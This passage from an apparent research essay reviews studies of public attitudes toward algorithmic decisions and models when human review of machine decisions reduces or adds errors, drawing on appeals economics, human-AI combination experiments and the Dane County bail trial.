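### What people dislike about machine decisions

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, asked 19 people in a British city to think aloud about 15 invented cases in which a computer refused someone a loan or a promotion, denied a driver the cheapest insurance, bumped a passenger off a flight or froze a bank account. One participant complained that the system was "simply reducing a human being to a percentage" and ignoring the person's actual ability. Others disliked having no chance to negotiate, or objected that the computer judged one person by how others had behaved. But some accepted a refusal if the person could have avoided it, for example by asking for a smaller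 loan. In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), interviewees in four countries similarly thought that algorithms made decisions less flexible and compassionate.

These complaints resemble the philosophers' arguments, but the interviews cannot show how common the complaints are or whether people would have been happier with a human decision. Binns and colleagues included no human decisions for comparison. Their online experiments, with 325 and 65 people, did not measure dignity. The team had dropped questions about respectful treatment, such as whether people could express their views and feelings, partly because those questions made little sense when a computer had made the decision.

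### A hearing before a machine

Mashaw's argument for a hearing supports a human decision only if a machine cannot listen. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested whether the public believes that machines cannot. In their first experiment, 1,710 Americans each read one story in which a man called John Smith was refused a refund for a camera, denied bail, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether people could follow the reasoning. They described both kinds of decision-maker as highly competent. A second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail story. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

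| Change to the story | Effect on fairness rating, first experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| John has a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| People can follow the reasoning | +0.305 | +0.295 |

A hearing before the algorithm raised fairness ratings about as much as a hearing before a human. In the second experiment, participants thought an algorithm that held a hearing and reasoned clearly was as fair as a human judge who did neither. That comparison favours the algorithm, because human judges can do both too, and participants rated those who did as fairer than an algorithm that did the same.

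Chen and colleagues also estimated how much different beliefs contributed to the human judge's higher score. In the second experiment, beliefs about accuracy explained 29 percent of the gap, beliefs about thoroughness 27 percent, the belief that the judge understood John's perspective 12 percent, and the belief that John felt he had a voice only 2 percent. These figures depend on a strong assumption that the data cannot confirm. Someone who dislikes algorithms might call them both unfair and inaccurate, and that dislike could then be counted as a concern about accuracy. If the estimates are roughly right, though, much of the apparent preference for a human judge comes from wanting a correct result.

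The effect of the hearing is also hard to interpret. The stories described it as a way to help the decision-maker assess John's credibility and emotions, so participants may have expected it to produce a better decision. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites work from 1990 with a finding close to Mashaw's claim: people thought a procedure fairer if they could speak, even when it was too late to change the decision.

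### Human oversight and the chance to contest

A law can require human oversight of a decision without giving the affected person any contact with the overseer. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, compared this kind of oversight with explanations and a right to contest. They told 267 people about a bank that had refused Kim a loan for a house or a holiday. The right to contest accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in how fair people thought the procedure was, after allowing for the other factors. Explanations accounted for about 22 percent of the variation in how well people thought the bank had informed Kim. Human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair people thought the procedure was, and a further statistical test favoured "no effect" by about seven to one.

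People rated Kim's voice in the process negatively even when Kim had the right to contest the decision. On a scale from −3 to 3, the ratings were −1.84 without this right and −0.81 or −0.65 with it, depending on its form.

The result for oversight may reflect how little the human did. The expert in the story supervised only cases in which the software's result was uncertain, so Kim's file might never have reached a human. A later study, *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), interviewed 21 people who rent out holiday homes, then surveyed 223 people about a city's efforts to find illegal rentals. Respondents thought a human working with software was more able and more benevolent than software alone. The decision-makers' perceived ability and integrity predicted how fair respondents found the process, but perceived benevolence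 did not. This suggests that people value the human partly for competence and honesty, whereas critics of automation often emphasise warmth.

In medicine, a human in a supporting role may add little to people's trust in AI. *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians* reports that people trusted a physician's diagnosis more than an AI's, but trusted AI with human involvement no more than AI alone.

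### How much accuracy people would give up

Researchers can measure how much people value a human decision-maker with a conjoint experiment, in which participants choose between options whose features vary randomly. This shows how much each feature affects their choices. *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024) reports one with about 9,000 Americans, each of whom compared ten pairs of decision-makers for either bail or bank loans. The decision-makers differed in how many released defendants committed crimes or how many borrowers defaulted, and in how often they wrongly jailed or refused loans to white people and members of minorities.

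About 3,000 of these respondents chose between a human and an algorithm. When the two performed equally on average, respondents were more likely to choose the human, by 7.6 percentage points for bail and 4.3 for loans. In the bail scenario, an algorithm could overcome this preference if its crime rate was 8 points lower than that of an otherwise identical human. The preference also varied greatly between people. For bail, Republicans favoured the human by 12.7 points and Democrats by 4.5.

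Respondents' choices also depended on how well they believed humans and algorithms actually perform. Those who thought humans were both fairer and better at preventing crime chose the human judge 63 percent of the time, while those who thought this of algorithms chose the algorithm 56 percent of the time. Some may have doubted the figures they were shown and relied on their own view of who makes fewer mistakes.

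While Bansak and Paulson's respondents judged decisions about other people, Wang and colleagues asked 1,919 American job seekers which of two hiring systems they would want to assess *them*, and repeated the question eight times with different pairs. Respondents were 27.2 percentage points more likely to choose a system if a human made the decision after an AI had screened applicants or made suggestions. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 percent of qualified applicants had nearly the same effect, at 28.5 points. The chance to have a human review a rejection added 15.6 points, a right to ask for a human from the start 12.9, an explanation 12.8, and an independent bias audit 6.8. The audit, Huq's preferred remedy, had the smallest of these effects, perhaps because it gives rejected applicants nothing they can use.

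The experiment also tested whether people want a review only because it corrects mistakes. The effect of a review averaged 15.6 points and was nearly the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10 or 30 percent of qualified applicants. The researchers could rule out a difference of more than 3 points with reasonable confidence. If people valued a review only for correcting mistakes, the effect should have roughly tripled, from about 8 points to about 23.

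In some of the systems, the AI first screened the applicants and a human chose only among those who passed, so no human saw those it rejected. Job seekers valued this arrangement almost as much as one in which the AI only made suggestions and a human decided (25.7 points against 28.7). Either they valued a human's presence for its own sake, or they did not notice that this human could not reverse a mistaken rejection by the AI.

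This is the best evidence in these studies that people want something from human involvement besides fewer mistakes, but it does not show that they want dignity. Wang and colleagues note that respondents may have doubted that a review would work in a system with many errors. Respondents may also have taken the offer of a review as a sign that the system was more accurate than stated.

Respondents to medical surveys are similarly reluctant to rely on performance alone. In *Parental and carer views on the use of AI in imaging*, 97 of 146 parents and carers said they would prefer a doctor or nurse to check a child's scans even if AI were better at reading them. They may have expected the check to catch the few mistakes the AI still made, in which case their preference doesn't show that they would accept less accuracy. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a conjoint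 survey of 596 people in Singapore, found that responsibility for decisions and explainability mattered more to respondents than whether AI outperformed doctors.

### When people prefer the machine

Algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer human judgment even when a machine is more accurate, is far from universal. In a consumer survey reported in Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers*, respondents started with a human or an algorithm and could switch. They chose the algorithm 52.2 percent of the time. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), which appears to report the same survey, adds that people were especially receptive when the algorithm had a practical advantage. Sele and Chugunova (2022), in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, found that 66 percent of participants preferred an algorithm's recommendations to equally accurate human ones when they had to delegate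 a decision completely. However, choosing whose recommendation to follow is different from being the person a decision is about.

People also do not always think humans are more accurate than machines. Rolison, Gooding and colleagues (2024) found in *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?* that people credited human staff with agency and emotional experience, but thought computer programs were better able to avoid bias and error. A patient who holds both views has to decide which qualities matter more when a hospital rations treatment.

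Some people may want a human reviewer because they hope to influence the decision. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, suggest that people see human reviewers as easier to sway, and so more likely to give them a favourable outcome. In their online study, people who wanted more control over their lives had a stronger preference for human reviewers. Suspended drivers who cheated would have as much reason as honest drivers to want a reviewer they could persuade. Wang and colleagues summarise an earlier study by some of the same researchers, which found that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out.

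### Whether the preference has weakened

The 2026 hiring experiment shows that people still strongly prefer human involvement, at least among American job seekers. Many more people use AI now than when Binns and colleagues did their interviews, and familiarity could have made machine decisions more acceptable. But the earlier studies asked different people different questions, so comparing their results cannot show whether the preference has grown or shrunk.

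The findings about hearings may be the most dated. Chen and colleagues ran their experiments in September 2020 and March 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and asked people to imagine speaking to a computer that transcribed their words for an algorithm. People who now talk to chatbots every day may find a hearing before a machine more natural, or may have learned to distrust it. Chen and colleagues expect the fairness gap to narrow where algorithms can be shown to be more accurate. Such evidence would reduce the part of the preference for human decisions that comes from beliefs about accuracy, but Wang and colleagues' results suggest that another part might remain.

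### Invented cases and other people's costs

Most of these participants had nothing at stake. They rated what happened to John or Kim, and even the job seekers were choosing between imaginary employers. People who have lost an income or a home may care more about how the decision was made, since earlier research cited by Wang and colleagues found that fair procedure matters most to people with bad outcomes. But they may also value a review less once they have to wait for it and fill in forms, both of which the hiring experiment left out.

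People also do not always act on their views of what is fair. On five-point scales, the job seekers rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 on average and their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. A steady flow of applications therefore does not prove that applicants accept an employer's hiring methods.

Feeling respected is also different from being respected. Wang and colleagues told respondents that a human review was available but not whether the reviewer would read the file, so respondents would presumably have found a sham review just as attractive. A courteous reviewer who approves every machine decision without reading the file might leave people satisfied while denying them the attention that Mashaw and Tasioulas think they are owed. A person can also receive careful consideration from someone they never meet and feel no benefit. Surveys can show whether people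 value human review, but a philosopher can consistently hold that people are entitled to it even if they don't care about it.

The largest gap in the research concerns people who can be harmed by someone else's review. Bansak and Paulson come closest to asking them, because their respondents had to weigh a preference for human judges against crimes that could affect the public. In the hiring experiment, reviews harmed nobody. Wang and colleagues did not ask job seekers whether they would still want every rejected applicant to get a review if some unqualified rivals would then win theirs and take the available jobs.

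## When human review adds errors and when it removes them

Reviewing every rejected job application would help some qualified people and some unqualified ones. Whether the reviews lower the total error depends on what share of the rejections were wrong and how well the reviewer can tell those from the correct ones.

### The break-even condition

Suppose a machine makes yes-or-no decisions and a human reviews some of them. Each change the reviewer makes then either corrects an error or adds one. Let p be the share of reviewed cases that the machine got wrong. The correction rate, c, is the chance that the reviewer changes a wrong decision, and the mistaken-reversal rate, w, is the chance that the reviewer changes a correct one.

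In an average reviewed case, the reviewer removes pc errors and creates (1 − p)w new ones. The change in errors per reviewed case is therefore

(1 − p)w − pc

and review adds errors whenever

w/c > p/(1 − p).

The right-hand side is the odds that the machine was wrong in a reviewed case. If a reviewer is five times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one, w/c is 0.2, and review lowers the total error only if the machine got more than one in six of the reviewed cases wrong.

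Suppose the machine decides 10,000 people's cases and gets 1,000 wrong. The reviewer corrects half of the errors they see (c = 0.5) and wrongly reverses a tenth of the correct decisions (w = 0.1).

| Who gets a review | Machine's errors among them | Errors corrected | Correct decisions reversed | Total error afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 10,000 people | 1,000 | 500 | 900 | 1,400 |
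| 1,000 who ask, half of them wronged | 500 | 250 | 50 | 800 |
| 1,000 who ask, 5 percent of them wronged | 50 | 25 | 95 | 1,070 |

The reviewer is equally good in all three rows. Anyone who defends universal review on grounds of dignity would have to accept 400 extra wrong decisions here. In the last row, the people who ask for review are less likely than average to have received a wrong decision. That could happen if people ask because they have time and confidence, regardless of whether the decision was wrong.

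### What happens as the machine improves

If a human reviews every case, p is the machine's error rate. For review to reduce errors, w must be less than one ninth of c when the machine's error rate is 10 percent, and less than one forty-ninth when it is 2 percent. A reviewer who corrects half the errors could wrongly reverse up to about 5.6 percent of correct decisions in the first case, but only about 1 percent in the second. The reviewer in the table would correct 100 of the better machine's 200 errors and add 980, leaving 1,080.

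This assumes that c and w stay the same as the machine improves, but they may not. The remaining errors could be in hard cases that confuse humans too, or they could be obvious, such as a mix-up between two people with the same name.

A sensible reviewer would also become more reluctant to intervene. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people check AI-assisted work, treats checking as a problem in signal detection. This theory separates a person's ability to tell errors from correct answers from their readiness to call something an error. The measure of ability is

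d′ = z(c) − z(w)

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. The reviewer in the table has a d′ of about 1.28. An equally able but more reluctant reviewer might wrongly reverse 1 percent of correct decisions and catch about 15 percent of errors. Checking all 10,000 of the original decisions, this reviewer would remove about 148 errors and add 90, for a total of 942. So most of the damage in the first row came from overriding too readily.

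But reluctance to change the machine's decisions helps less as the machine improves. If the machine errs 2 percent of the time, a reviewer of this ability does best by changing about three decisions in 10,000, which on balance removes less than one error. To an observer, this would look the same as a token review.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also warns that a test counting only the errors people catch "rewards suspicion". An employer who praises reviewers for finding machine errors, but never checks their other changes, will probably raise w.

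### Shavell's model of appeals

Review on request can do better than universal review because people know things about their own cases. The Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, used this idea to explain why courts let losing parties appeal. His model makes four main assumptions:

- People who lose know whether the first court made a mistake.
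- The appeal court is more likely to reverse a mistake than a correct decision, though it sometimes does both.
- People appeal if they expect to gain more than the appeal costs them, and the state can change that cost with a fee or a subsidy.
- The appeal court judges the case on its merits and draws no conclusion from the fact that someone appealed.

*Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process* (Shavell, 2003) gives an example in which the appeal court reverses 80 percent of mistakes and 30 percent of correct decisions, and a reversal is worth $100,000 to the person who lost. Someone who lost by mistake can expect $80,000 from an appeal, and someone who deserved to lose can expect $30,000. If an appeal costs $50,000, only those who lost by mistake will appeal. If it costs $10,000, everyone who lost will appeal, but adding a $40,000 fee would deter those who deserved to lose. If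 it costs $100,000, nobody will appeal, but the state could offer a $50,000 subsidy so that only those who lost by mistake would.

When only wronged people appeal, p equals 1, and the mistaken-reversal rate doesn't matter because the court never sees a correct decision. If the same court reviewed every case, it would add errors unless the first court was wrong more than 27 percent of the time. Appeals can also be cheaper than improving every first decision, because the state pays only for the cases that people bring. Shavell supposes that a mistake does $500,000 of harm and an appeal costs society $150,000. Since the appeal court misses a fifth of mistakes, the expected cost of a mistake falls to $250,000, which is $150,000 for the appeal plus $100,000 in expected remaining harm.

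The model fits some automated decisions much better than others. A driver suspended for fraud knows whether they cheated, but a refused borrower does not know whether they would have repaid, and a rejected applicant has not seen the other applications. Shavell accepts that appeals work less well when people cannot recognise mistakes, so his argument supports reviewing findings about the past more strongly than reviewing predictions.

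Under the GDPR, organisations must also normally handle requests for human intervention free of charge. If an account is worth 10,000 euros to a driver and the reviewer has the rates in the first table, an honest driver can expect to gain 5,000 euros from asking and a cheat 1,000, so both will ask. A fee of 2,000 euros would deter the cheats in theory, but it would also deter honest drivers who had just lost their income and could not pay it. Whether people appeal also depends on their position in the dispute. In *The Economics of Appeals*, Hylton and Kim (2026) model what litigants give up by appealing, and conclude that this makes plaintiffs in civil cases reluctant to appeal and defendants more inclined to.

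Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process”*, disputed the assumption that judges ignore the fact of an appeal. If only wronged people appeal, a rational judge will reverse every decision without reading the file. Everyone who lost then has a reason to appeal, so appeals no longer separate the wronged from the rest. Shavell replied in *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process”* (1996) that lawyers would think it unseemly, and perhaps an error in itself, for a judge to cite the appeal as a reason for reversing. That is a fair reply for courts, which have rules of evidence and a professional culture, but a clerk in an appeals team may have neither. Such a clerk will reinstate nearly all the drivers who complain if he believes that only honest ones do, and hardly any if he believes that everybody tries their luck.

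We can't tell whether appeals reduce errors from the share that succeed. In the second row of the table, 300 of the 1,000 people who ask for review win, and the total error falls to 800. If the machine had decided only 5 percent of their cases wrongly and the reviewer wrongly reversed 29 percent of the correct decisions, about 300 people would still win, but the total error would rise to about 1,250. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) reports that about three-quarters of American appeals fail. In those cases, the court could have upheld correct decisions or missed mistakes.

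Appeals can also change how carefully an organisation makes the first decision. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that the threat of reversal makes adjudicators decide better. Chopard, Marion and Roussey (2014), in *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*, show that judges who worry about their reputation may take more care, but judges who mainly want the final result to be right may take less, because they expect the appeal court to catch their mistakes. A company that buys decision software may also react in either way. For example, if a bank that has to offer reviews spends less on its model, the model's errors might rise from 1,000 to 1,300. Reviews that remove 200 errors would then leave 1,100, which is more than the bank made before anyone could appeal.

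### What a reviewer needs in order to help

If software suspends a driver because a location log shows a needless detour, a reviewer who has only the same log can reread it, perhaps less well than the software did. If the driver sends a photograph of a closed road, the reviewer has information the software lacked and a good reason to override it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes child-welfare call workers who used other information in this way and were more likely to override miscalculated risk scores.

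The reviewer must also get the information in time and in a usable form. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats oversight as signal detection, adds that inattention, low motivation and poor training can stop people from noticing the evidence in front of them.

A reviewer with no new information can still help if their mistakes differ from the machine's. Suppose the machine is wrong about 1,000 of 10,000 people, and a reviewer working alone would be wrong about 1,500. If the reviewer's mistakes include all of the machine's, the reviewer cannot correct any of them. If the two err independently, the reviewer would be right about 850 of the people the machine got wrong, but wrong about 1,350 of those it got right. The machine would therefore be right in 61 percent of their 2,200 disagreements. A reviewer who always trusted their own judgment would raise the total number of errors to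 1,500. To bring it below 1,000, they must judge when to defer to the machine, and *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites experiments in which people usually did this badly.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a general version of this point. The proof assumes that the human accepts the machine's answer whenever the two agree. If the machine is more accurate than the human, the two together are more accurate than the machine alone only if the machine was wrong in more than half the cases where the human overrode it. This is equivalent to the break-even condition, pc > (1 − p)w.

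They also examined seven medical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In the four studies where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, the final decisions were less accurate than the AI alone. In the other three, the final decisions were more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone. Counts from two of the studies show why catching many errors is not enough to improve accuracy.

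| | Knee MRI scans | Videos of bowel lesions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of AI alone | 80% | 73% |
| AI's errors corrected (c) | 66% | 42% |
| AI's correct answers reversed (w) | 20% | 5.5% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 77% | 80% |

The radiologists reading knee scans caught a larger share of the AI's errors but reversed far more of its correct answers. Their AI was also more accurate, and so harder to improve on. In 238 of the 249 cases where radiologists rejected a correct answer from the AI, they were sticking to a wrong diagnosis they had already made. They deferred too little, which does not fit well with the "dominance trap" that Campagner and colleagues suggest, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Reviewers who hear appeals usually see the machine's decision before forming a view of their own, so they may more often defer too much.

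*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) also examines overlap between what the human and the machine know. It models a person who treats a machine's advice as independent evidence although both rely partly on the same facts. For example, a doctor worried by a test result might count an AI's warning as a second reason for alarm, even though the AI was reacting to the same result. If the overlap is small, the advice still helps. If it is large, double-counting does enough harm that either the human or the machine should decide alone. In this model, full automation eventually becomes the best option if machines keep improving and people do not get better at using them.

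Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a person who does not know how good the machine is. If its errors tend to fall where the person's do not, the person can use its advice in a way guaranteed to help. If the errors tend to coincide, that guarantee is much harder to get. They compared forecasts by people and by language models and found that the errors did tend to coincide. Telling the models to look for factors that others might have missed reduced the overlap, but not consistently enough to remove it. They measure improvement over a human working without AI, whereas the question for a right to human intervention is whether the human improves on the machine. Shared errors are a problem there too, because a reviewer will tend to approve the mistakes they would have made themselves.

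### Appeals against unfavourable decisions

People rarely contest a decision in their favour. On the imaginary platform with 10,000 drivers, the software suspends 80 honest drivers and 160 cheats, and misses another 40 cheats, who will not ask for a review. If all 240 suspended drivers ask for one, and the reviewer again has c = 0.5 and w = 0.1, 40 honest drivers and 16 cheats get their accounts back. False positives fall from 80 to 40, while false negatives rise from 40 to 56. Total errors fall from 120 to 96.

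This one-sidedness has an advantage, because it puts the human where the software is most often wrong. A third of the suspended drivers are honest, so reviewing them lowers the total error as long as w is less than half of c. Only 40 of the 9,760 drivers whom the software left alone are cheats, so reviewing them would lower the total error only if w were below 1/243 of c. When the trait being detected is rare, as fraud is here, even good software is much less reliable when it flags people than when it clears them.

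Some legal systems make appeals one-sided on purpose. As Chopard and colleagues note, the American rule against double jeopardy bars prosecutors from appealing an acquittal, while France lets both sides appeal in serious criminal cases.

One-sided review may also change the first decisions. To avoid having suspensions overturned, a platform could set its software to suspend fewer drivers. More cheats would then keep driving, and nobody would appeal on behalf of the passengers they overcharged. In tennis the roles are reversed, and a ball-tracking system, Hawk-Eye, reviews human line calls. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, found that for balls within 20 millimetres of the line, review raised the rate of mistaken "in" calls by 8.6 percentage points and lowered the rate of mistaken "out" calls by 4.1 points. Within matches, officials became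 less likely to make the kind of error that Hawk-Eye had already overturned.

### When fewer errors do more harm

If a wrongful suspension and a missed cheat are not equally harmful, the break-even condition needs a weight. For appeals against suspensions, review increases harm when

w/c > p/(1 − p) × (harm of a wrongful suspension ÷ harm of a missed cheat).

The next table compares the reviewer from the last example with a more lenient one, who reinstates 90 percent of honest drivers and half of the cheats. The last two columns show the total harm, first if a missed cheat is three times as bad as a wrongful suspension, then if the reverse is true.

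| | Honest drivers suspended | Cheats missed | Total error | Harm if a missed cheat counts triple | Harm if a wrongful suspension counts triple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No review | 80 | 40 | 120 | 200 | 280 |
| Stricter reviewer | 40 | 56 | 96 | 208 | 176 |
| More lenient reviewer | 8 | 120 | 128 | 368 | 144 |

The stricter reviewer makes the fewest errors, but does slightly more harm than no review if a missed cheat counts three times as much as a wrongful suspension. If the weights are reversed, the lenient reviewer does the least harm, despite leaving the most errors.

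Setting the weights is a moral judgment, and the people involved will disagree. Drivers who depend on the platform for all their income will put a high weight on wrongful suspensions, while passengers who have paid for needless detours may prefer a low one. A single weight also hides differences between individuals, since a suspension may cost one driver a month's rent and another a little pocket money. If the drivers with the most to lose are more likely to appeal, the mistakes reviewers correct will be worse than average, and a simple count of errors will understate what review achieves. But cheats who drive full-time also have a lot to lose, so they may be more likely to appeal too.

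## Experiments on people who check or overrule algorithms

Experiments can measure how often reviewers correct a machine's errors and how often they reverse its correct decisions, but the earliest research compared people with formulas without testing the two together. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies comparing clinicians' predictions, such as whether a parolee would reoffend, with those of simple statistical formulas, and found that the formulas usually did as well or better. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), pooled the later studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. The formulas were substantially better in only 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, so in many cases the choice made little difference.

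A human-in-the-loop requirement creates a third arrangement, in which a person sees the machine's answer and then decides. Even when a formula is more accurate than a clinician, the clinician's corrections might still improve its results.

### People and machines together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured how well people alone, an AI alone and the two together performed. They calculated 370 effect sizes using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

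That average combines two opposite results. The combination outperformed both the person and the AI alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One research team found this contrast between two tasks that had the same kind of participants and equally accurate AIs.

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
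| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, human review helps least where organisations have the best reason to automate. The losses were also concentrated in tasks where people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), as in most decisions about loans, benefits and accounts. When people created something, such as a text or an image, people and machines together did slightly better than either alone, though that gain could be due to chance.

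The experiments varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any one workplace. Many used online workers with no training in the task, and most of the AIs were classifiers that are now outdated.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updates the earlier analysis to cover generative AI. AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because most of the experiments never tested the AI by itself. The loss looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap and the tasks differ, so the comparison does not show that people have become worse at checking machines. The researchers audited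 only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the extracted numbers may be wrong. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, so the analysis lags behind the models people use now.

### Deferring too much and too little

Reviewers can fail in two opposite ways. Automation bias lowers the correction rate because people accept the machine's errors without checking its output. They may fail to act because the system gave no alert, or follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Algorithm aversion raises the mistaken-reversal rate because people replace good advice with their own worse judgment. The same reviewer can make both mistakes, accepting wrong outputs and overruling correct ones.

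In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green compared 41 policies on human oversight with the evidence about how people use algorithms, and concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies require. In the experiments he reviewed, people struggled to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones, and usually made decisions worse when they departed from the algorithm's advice. Automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. This casts doubt on the expectation in the EU's AI Act that overseers will remain aware of the bias.

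Many policies also assume that people will oversee an algorithm better if they understand it. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust an algorithm's recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong or the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. In another experiment, people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing its mistakes.

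An algorithm can also influence people who feel free to ignore it. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk and less to other considerations. A person who signs off on a decision may therefore give more weight to whatever the software's designers chose to measure.

*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants estimated people's scores on a maths test, with the average score of similar test-takers as a guide. When that average combined men and women, participants underestimated women, who had done better than men. When it was specific to each sex, the gap between their estimates for men and women disappeared. These results are preliminary and come from one task, but they show that leaving a sensitive fact such as sex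 out of the software, a rule designed for machines that decide alone, can backfire when a person makes the final decision.

Some evidence goes against Green's conclusion, including a study he acknowledges, in which child-welfare call workers caught many miscalculated risk scores. The bird experiment and others like it show that people can improve on a machine if they are better at the subject than it is. The case against explanations has also become less clear. Explanations made no detectable difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that people gained more from generative AI when it came with explanations. That finding compares people using AI with people working alone, so it does not show that explanations help people catch a machine's errors. The experiments with explanations may also have differed from the others in other ways.

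Most of the research behind this dispute took place in laboratories or online, but two randomised trials tested risk scores with professionals whose decisions had real consequences.

### The bail trial in Dane County

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County in Wisconsin tested the Public Safety Assessment at bail hearings, where a court official either releases an arrested person on a signed promise to return or requires cash bail. This risk score uses age and criminal history to rate the chance that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and a second formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. The official received the score and the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the hearings and decided without them in the rest.

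A first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. There were hints that it made the judge more lenient toward women and stricter toward men it rated as risky.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used interim data on 1,891 cases to compare the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone. They counted release as a mistake if the person then missed court or offended, and cash bail as a mistake if the person would have done neither without it. But nobody can observe how people who had to post bail would have behaved without it.

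Random assignment solves this problem for the first two arrangements. Both groups of hearings contained the same mix of people, so if fewer released people offended in one group, the judge must have identified more of the risky people there. Subtraction then gives the difference in needless bail orders. The score never decided a case alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues had to calculate what would have happened if it had. When the judge released someone, the researchers knew the outcome and could check the score's recommendation against it. When the judge and the score both chose bail, the two were equally right or wrong. The remaining people, fewer than one in ten, were those the score would have released but the judge did not. The researchers calculated the best and worst possible results for them, which gave a range for the score's performance.

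Showing the judge the score did not detectably change the error rate. The judge disagreed with the recommendation in 30 percent of cases when it was not shown and in about 25 percent when it was. In most disagreements, the recommendation was harsher than the judge's decision. Compared with the judge's decisions, relying on the score alone would have led to more needless cash bail and, for new violent crime, a higher total error.

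The judge may have made fewer errors than the score partly by being more lenient. Only about 5 percent of the arrested people went on to commit a new violent crime, so by this measure nearly every bail order is a mistake, and a rule that released everyone would probably have made fewer errors than either the judge or the score. The judge, deciding alone, required cash bail in about 25 percent of cases, while the score recommended it in about 36 percent. Requiring bail less often would have led to fewer errors even if the judge were no better than the score at telling dangerous people from harmless ones.

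The ranking also depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. For missed court dates, the data indicated that the judge did better than the score if a needless bail order counted at least 1.63 times as much as a wrongful release. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35 times. Below these thresholds, the data did not indicate which did better. They did not indicate that the score did better at any weighting.

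Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the score's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and asked it to decide. Its decisions, too, were harsher and less accurate than the judge's. That result is now mainly of historical interest, and the model was given only a short list of each defendant's characteristics.

Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarised the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Seeing the score changed officials' decisions. Among people with the second-highest rating for new crime, officials released 45 percent on a signature when they saw the score and 58 percent when they did not. But 28 percent of people whose hearings included the score committed new crimes, compared with 27 percent of those whose hearings did not, and there was no significant change in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or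 racial fairness. Griffin and colleagues think the score predicted behaviour poorly in Dane County. They also estimate that the choice of bail would have changed the behaviour of only about 5 percent of arrested people.

If they are right, we learn little from the trial about what happens when people check an accurate machine. Research on other courts does not answer that question either, since decision aids have so far had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026).

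### Child protection workers in Colorado

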